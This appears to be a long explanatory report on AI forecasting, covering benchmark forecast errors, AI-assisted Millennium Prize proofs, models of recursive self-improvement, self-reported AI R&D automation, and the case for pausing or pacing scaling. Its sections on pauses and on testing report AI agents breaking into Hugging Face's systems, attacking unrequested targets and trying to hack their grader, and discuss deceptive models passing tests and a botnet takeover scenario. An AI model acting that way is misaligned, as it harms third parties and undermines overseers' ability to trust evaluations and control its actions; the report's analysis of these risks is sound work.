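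Still, the underestimates are probably real. The forecast of AI's share of work tasks was for the end of 2025, so Todd could score it in full. It was also too low. The largest benchmark errors are too big for a few months of waiting to explain.

### Why benchmark forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a benchmark is still hard for models, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

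Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth near zero, rapid growth in the middle and slow growth again near 100%. For a curve like this, it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer than the percentage:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose the share of questions a model gets right rises from 10% to 20% in a year. A forecaster who adds ten points a year will expect 50% three years later. Another forecaster might instead project the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which rose from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. Three more years at that rate would bring the odds to 0.25 × 2.25³ = 2.85, which is a score of 74%. The forecasts differ by 24 points, even though both forecasters have the same data and believe that progress is steady.

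Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

### How fast was *AI 2027*?

The *AI 2027* scenario made unusually specific predictions, so people could start checking them within months. Its authors estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd now puts it at 70–90%. He cites their August 2026 update and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It moderately overestimated the pace of progress, while forecasts such as his own for FrontierMath greatly underestimated it.

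If progress continued at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, the scenario's dates could be corrected by dividing the predicted time to each event by that fraction. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI automating coding in early 2027, about 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months and happen around March 2028. At 70–90%, it would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028.

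But a single figure for the pace hides large differences, since revenue ran well ahead of the scenario while overall progress was slower. The scenario's most important predictions are also still untested. In it, AI speeds up AI research enormously once it can do the coding, and a good match in 2025 and 2026 is little evidence that this will happen. The authors did most of the grading themselves, but bias in their own favour is less of a worry because they found that they had been too optimistic.

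### The surprise in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents predicted when AI would solve a long-standing problem like the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. The institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one.

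OpenAI announced a solution to another on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not, because the fluid's speed can become infinite within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the result, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as do two of the four statements whose proof would count as a solution to the official problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved both.

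OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but only in what the code proves. In October, the Cambridge paper *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the code does not match OpenAI's written proof. For example, one estimate in the written version is stronger than its counterpart in the code. The written proof could therefore still be wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

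The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would take its time over the review. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the institute requires two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. OpenAI says it won't claim the money. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also posted an AI-assisted proof of a version with no outside force, but outsiders can't fully check it until the two mathematicians release a missing file of numerical data.

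The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, had been open since 1859. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the logic, but no person has yet read the whole argument.

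These results are strong evidence that the survey's forecast of 2054 was far too late, even allowing for doubt about how to count them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge also says he steered Claude towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who thinks AI must solve such a problem alone could say that the event hasn't happened yet, but it would be odd to expect AI to need human help for another 28 years.

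A median of 2054 did not rule out 2026, and even a careful forecaster can be unlucky with a single early result. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin erred in the other direction. He had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was too early by less than nine months.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, and said its age suggested it would not be solved soon. That was reasonable in 2012, and the speed of the solution supports their view that nobody can reliably predict when an insight will come.

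However, some famous problems may have needed less insight than people assumed. In October OpenAI announced a proof for half of another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. A committee of physicists convened by the company accepted it in November. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten researchers like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. If so, only skilled labour was missing, and AI companies can now supply that in large amounts. Witten thinks the other half of the problem has no such starting point and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". How his guess turns out will help show whether AI can also replace insight.

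### Deadlines that came too early

Public statements by company leaders differ greatly from the panel forecasts. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades such predictions every year, rated this mostly false. In 2025 Musk defined superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, and predicted it would arrive that year or, if not, in 2026 "for sure". Models with abilities as uneven as GPT-6 Astra's do not meet that definition.

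Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata rated that false too, though readers disagreed about what he had meant. He was probably wrong in September 2025 if he meant the code that large companies adopt. Counting every line that any program generates would make the claim easier to satisfy but less meaningful. Todd's rule of thumb would have moved Amodei's deadline to as late as September 2026.

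Some benchmark forecasts were also too high. One popular commentator predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model had reached 37.2% when jessicata checked. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would complete more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage. But Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

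jessicata found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated it. These findings are compatible because they cover different people. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to say so publicly, and jessicata warns that this affects the collection. A panel such as LEAP asks all its members the same questions, including those who expect nothing remarkable. Todd's comparison is therefore a better guide to what informed people believed, while jessicata's is more useful for judging how far to trust a bold prediction in the news.

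Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. Even the $100 billion of annualised revenue that surprised the superforecasters is less than a thousandth of world output. The economy was easier to forecast because it doesn't change dramatically in most years, but the forecast wasn't trivial, since the same people had badly underestimated how capable the models would be. Someone who had known the benchmark scores in advance might easily have wrongly predicted mass unemployment.

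### Do benchmark errors change the date of AGI?

If forecasters underestimated benchmarks, their AGI dates may be too late as well. How far to move them depends on how closely benchmark progress is tied to AGI. In terms of odds, the correct revision is

new odds = old odds × P(result, if AGI is near) / P(result, if AGI is far)

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then models solve almost all of FrontierMath years earlier than expected. If that result was four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, the forecast should rise to 63%. If it was only one and a half times as likely, the forecast should rise to 39%. People who agree about the benchmark can therefore disagree about AGI because they estimate this ratio differently.

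The history of chess supports a low value. Muehlhauser quotes an account of early researchers who believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Machines eventually beat the champion, but with methods that were of little use for anything else. Mathematics could be similar. Computers can check proofs automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts, which they can't do as easily for managing an office or advising a client.

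Some evidence also supports a higher value. Todd had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, but models did well on FrontierMath and were helping to solve famous open problems at about the same time. Today's language models are also much more general than chess programs. The same kind of model that writes proofs can write software and answer questions about law, though often less well.

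The forecasters' errors about mathematics therefore seem to justify somewhat earlier dates for AGI than they gave before, but not dates as early as those for mathematics. In answers collected before the September results, LEAP's median expert still expected AGI around 2050, assuming it comes this century. The experts may already have corrected for the panel's earlier misses, in which case a reader who moves the date again for the same misses would be counting them twice.

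## How automated research and political decisions could move the date

AI systems that speed up AI research could produce better systems sooner, which could then speed up research more. Past trends would be a poor guide to this process. People could also choose to slow it down, and forecasters have to allow for that.

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but some people use the term for any model that helps its developers and others only for one that builds its successor alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this narrower possibility self-sustaining acceleration. Machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably"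 would. New ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. A standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, gives

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

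Here R is research effort and λ is the return to that effort, so doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β, so if effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of A lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and

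growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−λ). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if λ is smaller, each takes longer, even though AI does all the research.

The table sets β = 1 and follows A through ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement. The last column starts in January 2027 and assumes A is then tripling every year, a common estimate, so the first doubling takes about seven and a half months.

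| λ | Each doubling time, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, in first doubling times | Year of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 2030 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 2033 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 2039 |

Nobody knows whether ten doublings would be enough for AGI, so these years are only illustrative. But lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.8 delays the same improvement by nine years.

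Researchers can't measure λ anywhere near precisely enough to choose between these rows. One way to estimate it uses past growth. If A has grown at a steady rate, the rising effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, which means that

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

with both rates in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down. Other estimates they cite put the yearly gain in efficiency at 2.5 times for the first stage of training large models, and at 10 times when every stage counts. With the same growth in effort, those give ratios of 0.83 and 2.1. In the table, where β = 1, they would be the values of λ, and they are much further apart than 0.8 and 1.2.

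### What the model leaves out

The model's most doubtful assumption is that research needs only researchers. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and the rest on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the main attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

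Some better algorithms may also be useless without more compute. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until developers get more chips. The real relationship is surely less severe, but there is evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones.

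AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose a training run has two parts, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and even making it free would only halve the total. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other part too.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay between an improvement and the faster research that results from it. If a company needs four months to train and deploy a new model, it can upgrade its AI researchers only three times a year, however quickly they think.

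Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, a task with quick and clear feedback, without improving as fast at managing people or judging an unusual legal case. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow one could bring the automated coder forward by years but barely change the date of HLMI.

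Other omissions have the opposite effect. The model holds the number of chips fixed, but better AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than the one through algorithms, but it is already operating.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Outsiders know little about how much AI research is now done by AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI below are all self-reported.

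In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

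That 26% is a share of the work, which doesn't directly give a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, if work that Claude leads under supervision counts as substantially automated.

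Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but it was measuring gains in test scores, not the speed of research. Naam's point about Anthropic catching up with its competitors also applies, because a company can catch up quickly without any feedback loop.

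OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked.

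An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, though. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Planning research was still a tiny part of what the agents did. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than the year before, so AI doesn't explain all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

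An outside test gave a less impressive result. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 of computing each, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Human volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. METR's test was hard because people had already made many of the easier improvements. AI companies' private code may have more of them left.

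### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a rough test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in their data rises by about 6.5 points when A grows 2.7-fold. If e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, the loop sustains itself when

(λ / β) × e × 6.5 > 1

If λ / β = 1, e has to be more than about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

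The estimate of e comes from two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the first, in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity. That is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. At that rate, each doubling of A would raise research effort by only about half, whereas in the simple model it doubled effort.

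Staff probably overestimated their gain, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If the gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4% a point. But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

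Better data on how far AI research has been automated would help forecasters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not show how much of their research AI companies have automated, and propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how much compute they use to run AI systems that do research, for which there is almost no public data.

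AI can speed up progress without a self-sustaining loop. If companies keep adding chips, AI that makes researchers 50% more productive still brings the date forward. Full automation isn't necessary either, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out in criticising an argument in Anthropic's February risk report. But the size of the productivity gain matters. Soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

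Company insiders expect AI to be able to develop its own successors soon. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters outside the companies were more doubtful when METR asked them a related question in 2025, whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Those forecasts predate the evidence from 2026.

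### Limits on chips and electricity

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Companies can't keep that up forever, because they would run short of electricity, money or places to build. Suppose a capability needs 32 times today's compute, or five more doublings. At the current pace, that would take just under three years. If the doubling time rose to 14 months, it would take almost six years.

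Local politics already affects construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. These losses are small compared with the industry's total spending, but the opposition could grow. Better algorithms could partly make up for missing chips, though less so if they need large training runs to work.

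### Decisions to pause

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By early September some of the affected work had resumed under stronger controls and some was still paused.

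A second restriction shows how hard it is to slow research by limiting one model. On 7 August, after early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its staff to run the model in more secure environments. The following week, the computing hardware assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI tracked. But researchers shifted hardware to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Calculated from OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have delayed Astra, but OpenAI kept learning from its other models.

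Two weeks hardly matter to a forecast measured in years. A delay of several years would need many companies, and probably governments, to act together, and the signs in September were mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Yet Cunningham and colleagues had expected more political barriers because of his administration's earlier reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who relied on either signal alone could easily have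 been wrong about the next one.

Forecasters can separate the politics from the technology. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of an effective international slowdown, and gives AGI by 2032 a 10% chance if it happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

If the forecaster later thinks a slowdown is 60% likely, the overall figure falls to 22%, even though nothing about the technology has changed. A reader who sees only the two overall figures might wrongly conclude that AI had progressed less than expected. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason, which is that they show decision-makers what difference a policy would make, as a single probability can't.

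### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts influence some of these decisions. Investors who believe that AGI is close may pay for the chips that bring it closer, while a government that believes the same forecast may impose rules that delay it. A forecast can therefore change the date it predicts, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity and discuss among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

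Suppose that AGI by 2032 would have a 60% chance if nobody published a forecast, and that every ten points of published probability lead to precautions that lower the true chance by five. If p is the published probability, the true chance is

0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of exceeding human intelligence by a given date if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower that chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 60% then reduces the chance to 30%, which makes the forecast too high. The only forecast that remains correct after people react to it is 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. To find it, the forecaster has to predict the reaction as well as the technology. If the forecast attracts investment instead, the published number turns out too low.

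Past forecasts are harder to grade because they can influence political decisions. If a warning leads to a slowdown and AGI arrives late, the warning will score badly even if it was right about what would have happened without the slowdown. So far there is little sign of a slowdown large enough to explain why AI companies' leaders have missed their early deadlines.

Those leaders can also work to make their own predictions come true. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. It then directed its staff towards that goal, defined what would count and took the measurements that showed success. The announcement was useful evidence of the company's plans, but meeting the deadline is weaker evidence that it can forecast well than a correct prediction by an outsider would be.

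## The argument for understanding models before scaling them

If nobody can say when AI will exceed human intelligence, developers may build such a system before they know how it works. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, think that understanding should come first. Their arguments differ, but most rely on some of these premises:

1. The date is uncertain, and it could be soon.
2. Larger models may gain abilities that nobody predicted.
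3. Nobody understands present models well enough to rule out dangerous aims.
4. People could not undo some of the possible failures.
5. Gaining the missing understanding takes time.
6. Waiting costs less than the harm that it can be expected to prevent.

Existing forecasts support the first premise well. The AI Impacts survey gives even odds of HLMI by 2042, while Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. The second premise doesn't depend on whether new abilities appear suddenly, because developers can also be surprised by a skill that nobody thought to test.

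### Why testing may not reveal a model's aims

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) explains why developers can't yet rule out dangerous aims in their models. A model's behaviour comes from training, not from a programmer's instructions, so it could include an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power.

Developers test how models behave, but a deceptive model might behave well in tests. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may help somewhat but is obviously unreliable.

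The same ignorance makes the danger hard to prove. Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could look inside a model and catch it planning such behaviour. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. His essay supports the claim that developers can't rule out dangerous aims in their models, which is much weaker than the claim that models probably have them.

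By September 2026 there was more evidence from the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

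The attack is strong evidence that present training doesn't reliably keep agents on task. It is weaker evidence of a lasting desire for power, since agents that hack their grader may only be trying to do well on a test. People could recover from a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1% of a year's world output, so the premise about irreversible failures depends on worse cases.

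Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects basic disagreements that researchers haven't resolved, which makes it closer to an admission of ignorance than to a forecast. His case for caution would hold even if the chance were much lower, because human extinction would be so bad. MIRI goes further and calls extinction "the most likely outcome" if anyone soon builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

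### Three conclusions

People who accept some or all of these premises have drawn three main conclusions. The mildest is that companies and governments should fund interpretability research to speed it up. A stronger one is that developers should take each scaling step only when they have evidence that it is safe. The strongest is that developers should stop scaling until researchers understand the models.

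Amodei's 2025 essay argued for faster interpretability research. He asked AI companies to put more resources into it and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips. He thought these could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He opposed legally requiring companies to inspect their models' internal workings, because nobody knew what such a law should require.

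Yudkowsky had earlier reached a similarly modest conclusion in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that people should already be working on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. He did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

By November 2026, Amodei had moved to conditional scaling. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei suggested no values for the thresholds and left them to a qualified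 agency. Anthropic meanwhile postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 calls for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed its call for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down would be a good response. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) reports.

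Proposed pauses vary in length and scope. An open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign it, explaining in TIME that it asked for too little and that nobody could calculate in advance when AI would cross the critical thresholds. In 2024, TIME's *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* argued for postponing human-level AI until safety was solved, and acknowledged that this would also delay cures for disease and economic growth.

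The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and there is strong public support. MIRI wants a globally enforced moratorium on superintelligence "for as long as necessary", and Irving wants a pause now.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The six premises can't justify a permanent ban, because they give no reason to keep one once researchers understand the models. It would need a further argument, such as that humans could never control a superintelligent system, or that they should not want one even if they could control it.

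The table shows which premises each conclusion needs.

| Premise | Fund interpretability faster | Make scaling conditional on evidence | Stop until understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date could be soon | Adds urgency | Not needed if capabilities trigger the rule | Needed for a stop now |
| Abilities may be unpredicted | Not needed | Needed, or checks could cover only the steps known to be dangerous | Needed, or developers could stop just short of danger |
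| Nobody can rule out dangerous aims | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Some failures are permanent | Not needed | Serious harm is enough | Needed |
| Understanding takes time | Needed | Not needed | Needed, but also raises the cost |
| Waiting costs less than the harm | Not needed, since nobody waits | Needed for one step at a time | Needed for the whole wait |

Funding interpretability is the easiest conclusion to defend. It would help with ordinary faults even if AI never threatened anyone's life, and it doesn't commit anyone to a delay. The argument for a stop relies on almost every claim in the list, including the claim that a wait of unknown length would do more good than harm.

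The list leaves out another assumption behind any delay, which is that researchers can learn what they need from existing models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

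If the most dangerous traits appear only in models that nobody has built yet, someone in 2029 could make the same complaint about a pause in 2026. Amodei's answer is still reasonable for a delay of a year or two, since researchers can already study agents that cheat and attack computers. It is less convincing for a stop that must last until researchers understand something they have never been able to observe.

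Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant developer. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause mainly because of foreign competition or because of what would be lost by waiting.

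Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

### Will AI cross the threshold before researchers understand it?

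A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay wrote that the relevant question is whether people can solve alignment before superhuman AI arrives, not how long it will take to arrive. A simple model shows how the answer depends on the forecast.

Suppose researchers will understand the models well enough in u years. Suppose also that the time until AI crosses the dangerous threshold has a median of m years and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This rules out negative times and allows for a long tail of late dates. The chance that AI gets there first is

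P = Φ((ln u − ln m) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures how uncertain the date is, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With a median of 15 years, the middle 80% of the probability lies between 10 and 22 years if s = 0.3, and between 4 and 54 years if s = 1.

| Median time to the threshold | Uncertainty, s | AI arrives first, if understanding takes 10 years | AI arrives first, if understanding takes 8 years |
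|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 | 99% | 94% |
| 5 years | 1 | 76% | 68% |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 years | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 9% | 2% |
| 15 years | 1 | 34% | 26% |

More uncertainty moves the chance that AI arrives before we understand it towards 50%. If understanding takes 10 years and the median forecast is 15, raising the uncertainty, s, from 0.3 to 1 increases that chance from 9% to 34%. If the median is 5 years, the same change reduces it from 99% to 76%. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for acting early mainly when the central forecast is late. When it is early, the case is already strong, and more uncertainty raises the chance of having enough time.

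The combined forecast of survey respondents is even less certain than the wider forecasts in the table. In 2023 it gave HLMI a 20% chance within 8 years and 50% within 24, which implies an s of about 1.3. With that spread and the latest median of 2042, about 16 years away, HLMI has a 36% chance of arriving before a ten-year research programme succeeds. With s = 0.3, the chance would be only 6%.

Uncertainty mattered even more when Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, because the survey's median was then 44 years away. With s = 0.3, the chance of HLMI within ten years would have been less than one in a million, but with s = 1.3 it would have been 13%. Lifland and colleagues expect their milestone so soon that they don't need uncertainty to conclude that time is short.

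The result depends just as much on how long understanding takes, which is at least as hard to forecast. The commenter did not expect a satisfactory solution to alignment within 50 years. If it took 50 years, HLMI would have an 81% chance of arriving first, based on the survey's median and spread. Amodei was more hopeful in 2025, when he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier.

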